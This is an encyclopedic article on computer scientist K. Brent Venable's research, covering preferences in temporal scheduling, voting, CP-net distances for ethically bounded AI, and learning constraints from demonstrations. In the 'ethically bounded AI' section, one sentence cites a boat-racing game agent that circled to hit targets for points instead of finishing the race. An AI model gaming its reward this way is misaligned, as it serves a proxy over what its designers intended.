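# K. Brent Venable: Career and Research in Artificial Intelligence

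## Padova and NASA Ames: preferences in scheduling, up to 2012

Kristen Brent Venable is a computer scientist who works on how machines can represent, learn and combine preferences. In this field, a preference states, as a number or a comparison, how much someone wants one outcome relative to others. She is a professor of computer science at the University of West Florida (UWF) and a senior research scientist at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). She also directs the two institutions' doctoral program in intelligent systems and robotics, and was its first director, according to UWF's *Dr. Kristen "Brent" Venable*. She previously taught at the University of Padova in northern Italy, where she had earned her degrees, and was then a professor at Tulane University in New Orleans. The online bibliography *K. Brent Venable* lists at least 145 papers by her between 2002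 and 2025. The earliest are about scheduling, with space missions as the main example. Later papers cover voting, ethical limits on AI systems and models of human thinking.

### Education and the Padova post

Venable's first degree was in pure mathematics. She became interested in computer science in her third year at Padova. When Francesca Rossi, an AI specialist, joined the faculty, Venable wrote her master's thesis with her. In an interview for *IHMC speaker to discuss artificial intelligence* (Smiley-Height, 2025), Venable traced her decision to pursue a career in AI research to that period, when she read her first scientific paper in the field and finished her own research project. As a doctoral student, she interned at NASA's Ames Research Center in California under Robert Morris, who later introduced her to IHMC. She received her doctorate from Padova in 2005, with a dissertation on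 automatically learning preferences over schedules.

She was then a "tenured assistant professor" at Padova, according to both Smiley-Height and Tulane University's *K. Brent Venable*. Neither source gives a starting date. Assistant professors in the United States normally do not have tenure, but Italian universities at the time had a permanent entry-level post, *ricercatore*, which Italians often translate as "assistant professor". This is probably the post she held. She left for Tulane in 2012.

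### Hard constraints, soft constraints and time

The work at Padova and Ames belongs to constraint programming, a branch of AI in which the user states conditions and a general-purpose program searches for an answer that meets them. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2008), in *Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization*, use a university timetable to show a problem with this approach. Some conditions are hard constraints, which every acceptable solution must satisfy, such as the rule that a teacher cannot take two classes at once. Others are wishes, such as a teacher's wish not to work on Fridays or the university's wish to use smaller rooms where it can. If the user enters the wishes as hard constraints too, there may be no possible timetable, but if the user leaves them out, the program has no basis for choosing a good timetable over a bad one.

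A timetable can satisfy a soft constraint to different degrees, each with a preference value. With fuzzy preferences, these values run from 0 to 1, and a solution's score is the value of its worst-satisfied constraint. The program looks for the solution with the highest score.

In scheduling, the constraints concern time. In a simple temporal problem, the unknowns are moments, such as the start and end of an activity, and each constraint limits the gap between two moments X and Y to a single interval, a ≤ Y − X ≤ b. *Temporal Constraint Reasoning with Preferences* (2001), by Lina Khatib, Paul Morris, Robert Morris and Rossi, attached a function f to each interval, giving every permitted gap a score f(Y − X). The result is a simple temporal problem with preferences. Venable joined the work afterwards and published her first papers on it in 2002.

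The fullest account is a 2007 journal article by Khatib, Morris, Venable and colleagues from the Ames and Padova groups. *Constraint-based Temporal Reasoning with Preferences* uses an example from Landsat 7, an Earth-observing satellite that has to turn (or "slew") an antenna towards a ground station before it can send data down. Slewing sometimes shakes the satellite slightly, so it should not overlap with scanning. But delaying the slew may shorten the contact with the ground station and reduce the amount of data sent. In the article's model, the slew takes 3 to 10 units of time, the shorter the better, and the next image may start 3 to 20 units after the slew begins, ideally just as the slew stops.

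In an example with invented scores, schedule A gets 1.0 for the length of the slew, 0.6 for the delay before the next image and 0.8 for the length of the ground contact. Schedule B gets 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. Each schedule is worth its lowest score, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.6. Adding the scores would instead favour A, by 2.4 to 2.3. Khatib and colleagues defend using the minimum as a cautious attitude that suits space and medical applications, where avoiding risk is the main goal.

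### What keeps the problem solvable

Computing time is a second reason for using the minimum. A standard shortest-path method solves a simple temporal problem without preferences in polynomial time. With arbitrary scoring functions the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The 2007 article gives a short proof. Suppose Alice wants to swim either three to four hours before lunch or three to four hours after it. Her constraint has two intervals, and problems that allow several intervals per constraint are NP-hard. The same constraint can be written as one interval, from four hours before lunch to four hours after, with a function that marks the two acceptable stretches "true" and everything between them "false". Arbitrary scoring functions can therefore express problems with several intervals per constraint, so problems that allow such functions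 are at least as hard.

Three conditions together are enough to prevent this. First, the scoring functions must be semi-convex, which means that for any level y, the gaps scoring at least y form a single interval. Roughly, the function has one peak, as it does for "as short as possible" and "as near to noon as possible". Second, the preference values must be totally ordered, so that any two can be compared. Third, the combining rule must be idempotent, which means that combining a value with itself returns the same value. The minimum of 0.7 and 0.7 is 0.7, but their sum is 1.4, so addition fails. Khatib and colleagues note that the minimum is the only rule that passes on a totally ordered scale, so this particular guarantee of speed requires the cautious rule.

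When the three conditions hold, a solver can "chop" the problem. It picks a level, say 0.7, and discards every gap that scores lower. Each constraint then allows a single interval, from a to b, which leaves an ordinary simple temporal problem. To check it, the solver turns each constraint into two arrows between its moments, one with weight b and one in the opposite direction with weight −a. If the weights around any loop add up to less than zero, the constraints contradict each other, and the solver tries a lower level. Otherwise it tries a higher one. The solutions at the highest level that still has any are exactly the best schedules. In the invented example, chopping at 0.7 rules out A but not B.

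The running time grows as k × n³, where n is the number of moments and k is the number of digits of precision. On random problems with 50 moments, in which a fifth of the constraints were non-trivial, the chopping solver took 0.05 seconds on average. A more general solver, which stores and updates a score for every gap, took about 35 minutes.

### The weakest-link objection

The minimum depends only on the worst score. A third schedule, C, with scores of 0.7, 1.0 and 0.9 would match B on the slew and the ground contact and clearly beat it on the image delay, yet both would be worth 0.7. Rossi and colleagues call this by its established name, the "drowning effect", and concede that the fuzzy approach is sometimes too pessimistic. One remedy they describe, lexicographic constraints, compares two schedules on their worst scores, then on their second-worst if those tie, and so on until the scores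 differ.

Venable and the Ames group had encountered the problem by 2003. *Tractable Pareto Optimization of Temporal Preferences* (Khatib, Morris and colleagues, 2003) illustrates it in the group's own method with an imaginary Mars rover. The rover takes two readings, lasting 3 units of time and 1 unit. Its computer must be on during each reading, but for as short a time as possible to save power. The first reading requires the computer to run for at least 3 units, which fixes the worst score. The minimum rule therefore scores running the computer for 1, 2 or 3 units during the second reading equally, although anything over 1 wastes power.

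Their method keeps the minimum but applies it repeatedly. The solver first finds the best schedules in the usual way. It then looks for a "weakest link", a constraint with the worst score in all of them, restricts that constraint to its best gaps and resets its score to the top value so that it no longer limits the overall score. Then it solves the problem again. In the rover example, the second reading is now the weakest link, and the solver cuts the computer's time to 1 unit. The procedure stops when no constraint remains stuck below the top score. Khatib and colleagues proved that the surviving schedules are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other schedule improves on one constraint without doing worse on another. The procedure still runs in polynomial time.

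This decides between B and C, but A is still eliminated in the first round, because the procedure only narrows the set of schedules whose lowest score is as high as possible. The authors' guarantee also applies to fewer scoring functions than before. It covers straight lines and arches but not step functions. Counting A's higher total would require summing the scores, which the authors set aside in 2003 as "apparently intractable". However, *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences* (Bresina, Khatib and McGann, 2006) reports that a 2004 paper by Paul Morris and others reduced the summing version to linear programming, which is solvable in polynomial time, provided that the scoring functions consist of straight segments forming an arch. At least for functions of that shape, the case for using the minimum now rests more on caution than on speed.

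### Learning preferences from rated schedules

All these methods require someone to write down the scoring functions. Experts often cannot do that, though they can recognise a good schedule. Venable addressed this problem in her dissertation and in one of her first papers, *Learning and solving soft temporal constraints* (2002), written with Rossi, Sperduti and others. The paper's algorithm infers scores for the individual gaps from ratings of complete schedules. The 2007 article gives the full design.

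The learner knows the hard intervals and has to find the functions. It assumes that each one is a parabola, a·d² + b·d + c for a gap d, with a no greater than zero so that the curve keeps a single peak. Every function starts out flat at 1. For each rated schedule the program computes its own rating, which is the lowest of the parabola values, compares it with the rating it was given, and nudges all the a's, b's and c's in the direction that shrinks the squared error. This is gradient descent, and it needs smooth functions, which the minimum is not. When it works out the nudges, the program therefore replaces the minimum of the scores α₁, …, α_ν by

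−(1/β) · ln( (1/ν) · Σ e^(−β·α_i) ),

which comes closer to the true minimum as β grows (the experiments used β = 8). If a nudge makes some a positive, the program sets it back to zero. At the end it cuts the curves off at 0 and 1.

Khatib and colleagues tested this on random problems with 15, 20 and 25 moments. They trained the learner on 500 to 700 rated schedules, fewer than 1% of those possible, and then used it to rate the same number of new ones. Its mean error ranged from 0.004 to 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, and larger problems were not noticeably harder. A run took between two and a half and about eight minutes.

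These figures are good, but for an easy version of the task. The ratings came from randomly generated problems rather than a human expert. The hidden scoring functions in those problems were parabolas, the same kind of curve the learner was fitting, and the ratings contained no noise. The experiments did not test whether a mission scientist's judgments resemble the minimum of a set of parabolas. They also had no baseline, such as the error from always guessing the average rating. Each rating was the lowest of many scores, so the ratings may well have been close together, which would make a small error easier to achieve.

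### Events outside the planner's control

Events outside the planner's control can also make a schedule fail. For example, clouds may cover a satellite's target, or a volcano it is supposed to photograph may erupt for longer than expected. *Uncertainty in Soft Temporal Constraint Problems* (Rossi, Venable and Yorke-Smith, 2006) combined preferences with an existing model in which nature, not the planner, determines some of the durations. The planner then has to know whether the problem is controllable, as well as whether a good schedule exists. There are three versions of controllability.

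Suppose a satellite makes a recording that lasts three, four or five minutes, depending on the target, and the downlink has to start within two minutes of the recording's end. This problem is strongly controllable, because one fixed schedule, starting the downlink five minutes after the recording began, works for every length. If the limit is one minute instead of two, no fixed start works, but the operator can wait for the recording to end and then start the downlink. The problem is now dynamically controllable, because a strategy that relies only on what has already happened can always complete the schedule. If an antenna also has to begin warming up exactly five minutes before the downlink, the problem is only weakly controllable. There is a right time to switch the antenna on for each length of recording, but the operator would have to know the length in advance. *Temporal Reasoning with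 Preferences and Uncertainty* (Yorke-Smith, Venable and Rossi, 2003) ranks strong controllability as the most demanding of the three and weak controllability as the least.

Preferences turn these yes-or-no questions into questions of degree. If the downlink in the two-minute example scores 1.0 when it starts at once, 0.8 after one minute and 0.5 after two, the fixed start guarantees only 0.5, while waiting for the recording to end guarantees 1.0. The algorithms of Rossi and colleagues test whether the planner can reach the best possible score whatever the timing of the events it doesn't control. If it can't, the tests for strong and dynamic controllability return the highest score it can guarantee.

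Their main finding is that, under the same conditions that made chopping work, adding preferences does not make any of the three properties harder to test. This is valuable for dynamic controllability because a polynomial-time test already existed. Weak controllability was already computationally hard to test and remains so. A limitation of the model is that it treats all possible durations of an uncontrollable activity as equally possible, so a recording length that occurs once a year weighs as much in the guarantee as one that occurs every day.

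### The Mars rover claim

Smiley-Height writes that Venable developed her dissertation at NASA Ames "in support of the Mars Rovers Spirit and Opportunity". Alcuin School's *Kristen Venable* makes the weaker claim that she developed it "in the context of the planners" of the two rovers. The first wording suggests that NASA used the work to run the mission.

The rovers were part of the motivation. Rossi and colleagues name them among the NASA applications that could benefit from preferences, and the 2007 article describes how the learning method might fit into MAPGEN, the software the ground team used to draw up each rover's daily plan. During the mission, according to the article, people collected the preferences of scientists and engineers and adjusted the plans by hand. The researchers' own system "could allow" that process to start from better plans.

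The rovers landed in January 2004. A year later, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, who built and ran MAPGEN, reported in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that its users could state their wishes only as hard constraints, apart from a limited way of favouring certain start times. A scientist could require three images of the atmosphere to be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest spacing that would fit. They list this as a shortcoming and cite the 2001 and 2003 papers on temporal preferences among the methods they were then building into the system.

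That effort seems to have stayed in the laboratory, at least for the first two years. In 2006 Bresina and colleagues wrote that temporal preferences "cannot be formally encoded in MAPGEN". Scientists passed some preferences on by word of mouth, and the planners tried to satisfy them if there was time. The team had added preferences to a research version, which optimised the sum of the scores rather than the minimum. It ran its experiments on a simplified stand-in for MAPGEN, using 500 artificial problems, each with forty activities of a single type and randomly chosen durations, priorities and start-time limits. Opportunity kept working until 2018, so a later upgrade is possible, but none of these accounts reports one. On this evidence Alcuin School's wording is the more accurate of the two, because the rovers inspired Venable's early research and NASA's planners took an interest in it, but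 the plans that went to Mars were made without it.

### From one planner to several people

Most of the scheduling work treats preferences as if they came from a single source, but the 2006 article on uncertainty also includes an example with three friends, Alice, Bob and Carol, who want to meet for a drink and then go to dinner. Each option is rated by the set of friends who like it instead of by a number. Alice and Carol like meeting at 8:00 and the nearest restaurant, Bob likes meeting at 8:30 and the farthest restaurant, and nobody likes meeting at 9:00. The solver combines two choices by keeping the friends who like both, so meeting at 8:00 and eating at the nearest restaurant pleases Alice and Carol, while meeting at 8:30 and eating at the farthest pleases Bob. These two plans are not comparable because neither set of friends contains the other. Ranking them by the number of friends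 pleased would already be a voting rule.

The example doesn't involve preference aggregation, which means combining several people's or agents' preferences into one decision, for example by voting. The choice between the minimum and the sum matters more in that setting. If the three scores of schedules A and B belonged to three people, we would choose B if we compared the minimum scores, to protect whoever fares worst, and A if we compared the sums, for the larger total.

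Venable began publishing on group preferences in 2004, with a paper that extended CP-nets (compact diagrams of conditional preferences) to several agents. She followed it in 2005 with two papers, one titled *Aggregating preferences cannot be fair*, on whether any rule can fairly combine preferences that leave some options incomparable. In 2007 she published on finding the winner when options are compared in a sequence of majority votes. By 2011 her work on soft constraints and voting had come together in a method for several agents, each with their own soft constraints, to make a joint decision by voting on one variable at a time. That year she, Rossi and Toby Walsh published *A Short Introduction to Preferences: Between Artificial Intelligence and Social Choice*, a book that covers both the constraint methods of her Padova years and social choice, the theory of how groups decide.

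## Tulane and IHMC: from preferences to ethical principles, 2012 to 2019

### The joint appointment

Venable joined Tulane in 2012 as an associate professor of computer science, with a joint appointment as a research scientist at IHMC in Pensacola, Florida. Robert Morris, her supervisor at NASA Ames, had introduced her to Ken Ford, IHMC's founder and chief executive, which led to the joint appointment. Ford had earned a doctorate at Tulane in 1987, according to *Amped Up* (2017), an article in Tulane University's magazine.

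According to Tulane University's *New Faculty 2012–2013*, Venable had by then been an assistant professor at Padova for six years, so she probably started there in about 2006. She was still an associate professor at Tulane in March 2017. Tulane's faculty page has "Professor" under her name but "associate professor" in the biography below it, so she was probably promoted later.

During these years she looked for flight paths that make landing helicopters quieter, working with Morris, and modelled how the direction of a sound affects attention, working with the neuroscientist Edward Golob. But her work on ethics grew out of her research on voting.

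### Bribery, election control and two collaborators

Venable first published with Nicholas Mattei in 2012, in papers co-written with Rossi and Maria Silvia Pini on bribery, in which an outsider pays voters to change their votes. A voting system has some protection if the cheapest effective set of bribes takes too long to compute. *Bribery in voting over combinatorial domains is easy* reports that this computation is easy when the decision is made up of several features. A 2013 article by the same four extended the work on voters whose preferences take the form of CP-nets. Mattei later worked at IBM Research and had moved to Tulane by 2019.

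Andrea Loreggia joined the group by co-writing papers in 2014 and 2015 on another way to rig an election, by replacing candidates or votes. He then became a postdoctoral researcher at Padova on a project that Rossi led.

The bribery and control papers examine whether someone can distort the voters' preferences. Even without such distortion, a vote can produce a harmful decision, and Rossi's project was about this problem.

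### The Future of Life Institute project

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supports research on the risks of powerful technologies, funded the project. Its listing for *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* shows a recommended grant of $275,000, with Rossi as primary investigator. In January 2017 slides with the same title, Rossi names five research partners: herself, Venable, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, the philosopher John Tasioulas of King's College London, and Brian Williams of MIT, who works on robotics and scheduling. Venable's contributions included a 2016 Tulane course, "Ethics for Artificial Intelligence", and a repository of papers on the subject. Several Tulane students also worked on the project.

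Rossi led the funded project, which studied decisions that people and machines make together, with driving, health care and assistive technology as examples. According to *Amped Up*, however, Venable "now has a grant" from the institute to study safety and ethics in self-driving cars. She may have led the Florida part of the project, since the article also credits her with designing an "IHMC ethics project".

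Self-driving cars were nevertheless one of the project's two test scenarios, and Venable discussed them in the article. She said a car's AI system has far more information than a human driver, because its sensors cover all directions at once and it tracks the speed of surrounding cars, so it can take evasive action using information a person could not access in time.

The article then describes a child running into the road. The car can only hit the child or swerve into a tree, which might injure its passengers. Venable replied that a human driver would not know how to handle some of these situations in a split second either. She added that Mercedes-Benz had recently announced that its future cars would always protect their passengers. The company had received much criticism, she said, but felt it had to protect its customers. She did not say which choice she thought was right. Better sensors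 may make such dilemmas rarer, but someone still has to decide what the car should do in them.

### Ethical laws as constraints

The five partners published their plan in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016). The plan starts with hard constraints for the basic ethical "laws", such as not killing anyone. Rules of everyday morality rank below these constraints. They have priorities, can depend on the context and may give way if breaking one leads to a better result overall.

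The plan also limits the risk of breaking a law. A car cannot guarantee that it will never hit anyone, but it can reject any route or manoeuvre whose estimated risk is above a set level. This requires probabilities, unlike Venable's 2006 work on uncertain schedules.

Finally, the partners wanted to replace preference aggregation with what they called "fusion". They asked whether a system could treat ethical principles as the preferences of one more "dummy" agent, but the other agents could then outvote the principles. Fusion is meant to keep each agent's preferences consistent with its moral values and stop them from overriding the principles. The paper was a proposal, without a formula for fusion, an algorithm or an experiment. It was among the winners of a competition for new ideas at the 2016 AAAI conference, a major AI meeting. In a summary written afterward, Rossi said "we intend to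 model" ethical principles and safety constraints.

Greene and colleagues pointed out that a rule such as "don't kill" does not specify which movements a machine must avoid, so the machine has to work out which ones would amount to killing in a given situation. Weighing consequences or imitating a virtuous person also requires a rich understanding of the situation. They concluded that all three approaches, fully implemented, seem to need "something like general intelligence".

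Even a well-understood rule can give a perverse result, as when a ban on crossing a solid white line leaves a car stuck behind a fallen tree. It can also fail to cover a case that nobody foresaw. Greene and colleagues cite Aristotle's view that a good judge also needs "equity", the ability to correct or supplement the law. They left open how to build this ability into a machine. Priorities can help when two known rules conflict, but not when no rule applies. Perverse results are most serious when they come from hard constraints, which the system is not allowed to override.

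### From rules to a moral ranking

A year later, *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) compared the existing ways of representing preferences with the main ethical theories. Hard constraints suit theories based on duties. An action is impermissible if it breaks a constraint, permissible if it is one of several solutions and obligatory if it is the only one. Adding up costs suits utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total benefit. Fuzzy preferences, which rate an option by its worst score, suit the view that one ethical violation spoils the whole option. The earlier scheduling work had involved the same choice between the sum and the minimum.

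The three proposed using CP-nets for theories that rank actions without numbers. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) gives a full account of this method. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, describes each option by its features, such as the road and the speed of a journey. A table for each feature shows which value someone prefers, all else being equal, and this preference may depend on other features. For example, a driver may prefer to drive slowly on a country road.

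Together the tables rank whole outcomes. One outcome beats another if the first can be turned into the second by changing one feature at a time, with each change being for the worse according to the tables. If no such series of changes exists in either direction, the two outcomes are not comparable. When the dependencies do not form a loop, the program can easily find the best outcome by setting the features that depend on nothing to their preferred values and then working through the rest. But comparing two arbitrary outcomes can be very slow, and Loreggia and colleagues warned that this could be unacceptable if a machine has to resolve a dilemma quickly.

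They also took up an idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1974 that morality requires judging preferences themselves and proposed a ranking of preference rankings. Their version would rank people's CP-nets by their distance from a "moral CP-net". In 2017 nobody had worked out an adequate way to measure that distance.

### Measuring the distance

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, supplied one. Venable and Rossi were the other two authors. The method goes through every pair of outcomes. A pair adds nothing if both CP-nets rank it the same way or neither ranks it, 1 if they rank it in opposite ways, and a penalty p if only one of them ranks it. The total is then divided by the number of pairs that at least one CP-net ranks:

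distance = (reversed pairs + p × pairs ranked by only one side) / (pairs ranked by at least one side)

The result runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. The penalty must be at least 0.5, because with a smaller value a detour through a third CP-net could be shorter than the direct distance. It must also be below 1, so that a missing ranking counts less than a reversed one. The experiments used 0.5.

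For example, a driver, Ann, can choose between two roads and two speeds, which gives four outcomes and six pairs of outcomes. Under one possible ethical principle, the motorway is better because it keeps traffic out of villages, and driving fast is better on the motorway but worse on a country road. The outcomes then rank, from best to worst, as motorway fast, motorway slow, country slow and country fast. Ann also prefers the motorway, but she likes to drive fast on either road.

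| Pair of outcomes | The principle prefers | Ann prefers | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway fast, motorway slow | Motorway fast | Motorway fast | 0 |
| Motorway fast, country slow | Motorway fast | Motorway fast | 0 |
| Motorway fast, country fast | Motorway fast | Motorway fast | 0 |
| Motorway slow, country slow | Motorway slow | Motorway slow | 0 |
| Motorway slow, country fast | Motorway slow | No ranking | 0.5 |
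| Country slow, country fast | Country slow | Country fast | 1 |

Ann's tables do not rank the fifth pair because each option has one feature she likes and one she doesn't. The total is 1.5, so the distance is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25.

The system compares this distance with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, Ann's preferences are close enough and the system follows them. If it is 0.2, the system works down her ranking until it finds an acceptable compromise, using a second threshold on the distance between decisions. Her favourite, motorway fast, also comes first in the ranking under the principle, so the system still chooses it. But if roadworks close the motorway, her next choice is country fast, which comes last under the principle. With a strict enough second threshold, the system would reject that and choose country slow.

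Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) describe the check against the principles in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*. They found in an experiment that following the principles did not make decisions significantly worse by the users' own preferences. This result does not show whether people would judge the decisions to be ethical.

### Shortcuts and neural networks

Each added two-valued feature doubles the number of outcomes. Nine such features give 512 outcomes and 130,816 pairs of outcomes, and computing the exact distance between two CP-nets of this size took about 33 seconds. No polynomial-time algorithm can decide even whether the distance is zero unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

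*On the Distance Between CP-nets* therefore offers two shortcuts that work directly from the tables and took about 27 milliseconds at that size. One of them, O-CPD, applies when the features can be put in a single order so that no feature in either CP-net depends on a later one. It first copies rows until corresponding tables have the same layout. Each row that differs then adds 2^(f + m − 1 − q) to a sum, where m is the number of features, f is the number that come after the row's feature in the order, and q is the number the row depends on. The program divides this sum by the largest possible total. Ann differs from the principle in one row, for speed on a country road, which adds 1 out of a possible 6. Her distance is 0.17 instead of 0.25 because the shortcut does not count the pair she leaves unranked.

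The researchers tested the shortcuts on randomly generated CP-nets, since they lacked real data. When used to judge which of two CP-nets was closer to a third, O-CPD gave a different result from the exact distance about 9% of the time. The other shortcut, I-CPD, which needs no common order, did so about 13% of the time.

The same four researchers then trained neural networks to estimate the distance between two CP-nets. They posted the paper, *CPMetric* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018), and revised it in 2019. The program turns each CP-net into a short list of numbers and uses the two lists to predict the distance. For each number of features from four to seven, the training set had about 800,000 pairs drawn from 900 random CP-nets.

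With four features, the best network's average error was 0.024 on the scale from 0 to 1, against 0.053 for I-CPD. With seven features, the gap narrowed to 0.025 against 0.037. The network was also much faster, taking 0.14 milliseconds per comparison with seven features, against 4.65 for I-CPD. In a second task, the network sorted each distance into one of ten bands. Its best F-score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was between 0.69 and 0.75 depending on the number of features, while random guessing would score about 0.19.

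The main weakness is the training data. Most pairs of random CP-nets are a middling distance apart, so the network saw few examples near 1 or near 0, where a strict ethical threshold would lie. When the researchers evened out the data for three features, the average error rose from 0.27 to 0.63 of a band. Results on random CP-nets are also weak evidence of how the network would perform on real people's preferences.

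### When one pair matters most

A more basic objection is that even the exact distance can be small when the single reversed pair is the one that matters morally. With a threshold of 0.3, the system lets Ann speed through villages because she agrees with the principle on nearly everything else.

Another driver, Ben, always drives at the speed the principle prefers but likes country roads better than the motorway. He reverses all four pairs that compare one road with the other, so his distance is 4 / 6 = 0.67. The system treats his harmless preference for country roads as a much greater departure from the principle than Ann's speeding, so any threshold that stops Ann also stops Ben.

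The cause is partly the structure of the CP-net. The preferred speed depends on the road, so a difference about the road affects more pairs than a difference about speed. Loreggia and colleagues note that differences in earlier features weigh more, but a feature's position reflects the dependencies between features, which need not match its moral importance. CP-nets also don't record how much worse one outcome is than another. Counting pairs is like adding up scores, in that many small agreements can outweigh one serious conflict. The minimum rule from Venable's scheduling work would avoid this, but it requires numerical scores.

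One alternative is to give the principle strict priority. In slides for a 2016 talk, Rossi suggested merging a moral CP-net with a personal one, so that personal preferences apply only where they are consistent with the ethical theory. This would stop Ann from speeding on country roads. But the principle in this example ranks every pair of options, so strict priority would leave neither driver any choice.

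A better remedy may be to combine the distance with the hard constraints of the 2016 plan. The system could forbid driving fast on country roads and use the distance only for the remaining outcomes. Ann would then have to slow down in villages, and a generous threshold could leave Ben free to take the scenic route. Alkhiri and Mouhoub (2022) later defined a similarity measure for CP-nets in which constraints rule out some outcomes, in *Constrained CP-nets Similarity*. As in the 2016 plan, however, someone still has to foresee which outcomes to forbid.

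### The origin of "ethically bounded AI"

The name for this approach comes from *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018), an essay that Venable did not co-write. Ethically bounded AI pursues its goals or its users' preferences only within limits set by ethical principles. The essay gives examples of what can happen without such limits, such as a program in a boat-racing game that circled to hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

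Rossi and Mattei explain the two thresholds in their essay and use their CP-net work with Loreggia and Venable as one of their two main examples. By 2019 the joint papers were presenting the distance as part of a research programme called "Ethically Bounded AI". Venable therefore helped to develop the approach, although Rossi and Mattei wrote the essay that defines it.

In their other example, a parent marks some films as suitable for a child and others as unsuitable. A recommendation program learns from these labels which films to avoid, even when an unsuitable film would earn it a higher reward. The designer can adjust how much weight these learned limits have against the reward.

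With CP-nets, someone has to write down the ethical ranking, but anyone can then inspect it. A system that learns from examples doesn't need a written ranking, though Loreggia, Rossi and Venable had warned in 2017 that such a system might be unable to explain its judgments and could pick up biases from its data. Rossi and Mattei wanted to combine the two approaches, for instance by using written ethical rules with learned goals, but did not yet know how to measure the distance between a rule and something a machine had learned. They also left open who should choose the principles and how a system should adapt when ethical views differ between cultures or change over time.

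## West Florida and IHMC: learning human limits and fast and slow thinking, from 2019

### A new doctoral program

Venable moved from Tulane to the University of West Florida (UWF) to launch its doctoral program in intelligent systems and robotics, which opened in fall 2019. According to UWF's *UWF and IHMC announce inaugural director for Intelligent Systems and Robotics*, her duties were to shape the program, hire faculty and recruit students. She said the program would have students "working on research projects as soon as they set foot on campus". UWF's *Faculty Profiles* listed her as director in July 2026, alongside three other faculty members, so she probably still holds the post in late 2026.

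In 2025 Venable told Smiley-Height that three of her doctoral students, Jaelle Scheuermann, Taher Rahgooy and Andrea Martin, had graduated and gone on to Meta, Loyola University and the Naval Research Laboratory. The article does not name the universities where they earned their doctorates. Some may have studied at Tulane, but Rahgooy was at UWF when he worked with Venable on the papers described below.

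Meanwhile, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a project at Tulane on ethical principles in group decisions. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the award as $167,374 for 2021 to 2023. The project aimed to model ethical principles, learn them from data, and build them into systems that help groups decide. It was meant to bring written rules and machine learning closer together, as Rossi and Mattei had proposed in 2018.

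Venable's role in the grant is unclear. A Tulane lab's page, *Modeling and Learning Ethical Principles for Embedding into Group Decision Support Systems*, labels it "collaborative research", so another institution probably held a linked award. UWF is an obvious candidate, but neither page names the partner or the investigators. The papers Venable co-wrote credit the Tulane award to Mattei alone.

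### Inferring unstated constraints

Hard constraints and CP-nets require someone to write the ethical principles down. But people also follow unstated rules, and sometimes break them, as when a driver speeds in an emergency. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), Glazier, Loreggia, Mattei, Rahgooy, Rossi and Venable tried to recover such rules from behaviour.

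In their test environment, an agent has to cross a grid of nine by nine cells from a start cell to a goal. It loses 4 points for a straight move, about 5.7 for a diagonal one and 50 for each violated constraint, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. A constraint can apply to a particular cell, to a direction of movement or to all cells of one colour. One move in ten fails and turns into a random one. The constraints are soft, so an agent that only counts points will make up to twelve extra straight moves to avoid a violation.

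The learner knows the grid and the ordinary costs but not the constraints. It sees a set of trips by an agent that does know them, and describes each trip by 92 counts: how often the trip visited each of the 81 cells, used each of the eight directions and entered cells of each of three colour types (blue, green or none). It then assumes that trips with a higher total reward are exponentially more likely:

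P(trip) ∝ e^(w · counts) × the chance that the moves turn out that way

The weights w are the rewards and penalties the learner estimates. The learner calculates how often an agent would do each thing under its current guess and compares the result with the demonstrations. Suppose the guess implies that an agent would enter three blue cells per trip, but the demonstrator enters only one every two trips. The learner then raises the penalty for blue in proportion to the difference, 2.5, and calculates again. It stops adjusting when the predicted and observed counts match. Researchers call this approach inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from behaviour to rewards.

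A second formula turns each penalty r into a probability that the cell, direction or colour is constrained:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − σ)/σ))

Here σ measures how much the rewards vary. A penalty of σ gives 0.5, and a penalty of 3σ gives 0.88. A penalty of zero still gives 0.27, so the results are more useful for ranking possible constraints than as literal probabilities.

Glazier and colleagues first compared their method with an earlier one by Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry, on a single grid with hard constraints and no failed moves. The new method did better with few demonstrations and about equally well with more. On random grids with soft constraints and failed moves, errors fell sharply as demonstrations increased, and the learner almost never invented a constraint. That count was lenient, because at the best setting an invented constraint counted as an error only if its estimated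 probability was more than 0.2 too high.

The penalties are attached to features, so a learner that has discovered a penalty for blue cells can apply it in a new grid. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) later presented the learning method on its own and emphasised this kind of transfer.

### A model of human choice

Once the agent has learned the constraints, it has two ratings for every move, one from a policy for reaching the goal regardless of constraints and one from a policy that accounts for them. Glazier and colleagues combined the ratings using multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model in which a person's attention switches between aspects of a choice while preferences build up. In 2019, Rahgooy and Venable had published a way to fit this model to observed choices.

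The paper's example is a student choosing lunch. The student rates salad 1 for taste and 5 for health, a burrito 5 and 1, and vegetable pasta 2 and 3. At each step the student thinks about only one aspect, taste with probability 0.55 or health with probability 0.45, and compares each dish with the average of the other two. If taste comes first, the burrito gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, the salad −2.5 and the pasta −1. These values then feed into the next step:

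new preferences = S × old preferences + new comparison

The matrix S keeps 90% of each old value and makes similar dishes slightly inhibit each other. If the student thinks about health next, the comparison adds 3 to the salad, takes 3 from the burrito and leaves the pasta unchanged. The salad now leads with 0.79, followed by the burrito at 0.15 and the pasta at −0.82. The process ends after a fixed number of steps or when one dish reaches a threshold. Since attention switches at random, the same student can choose differently on another day.

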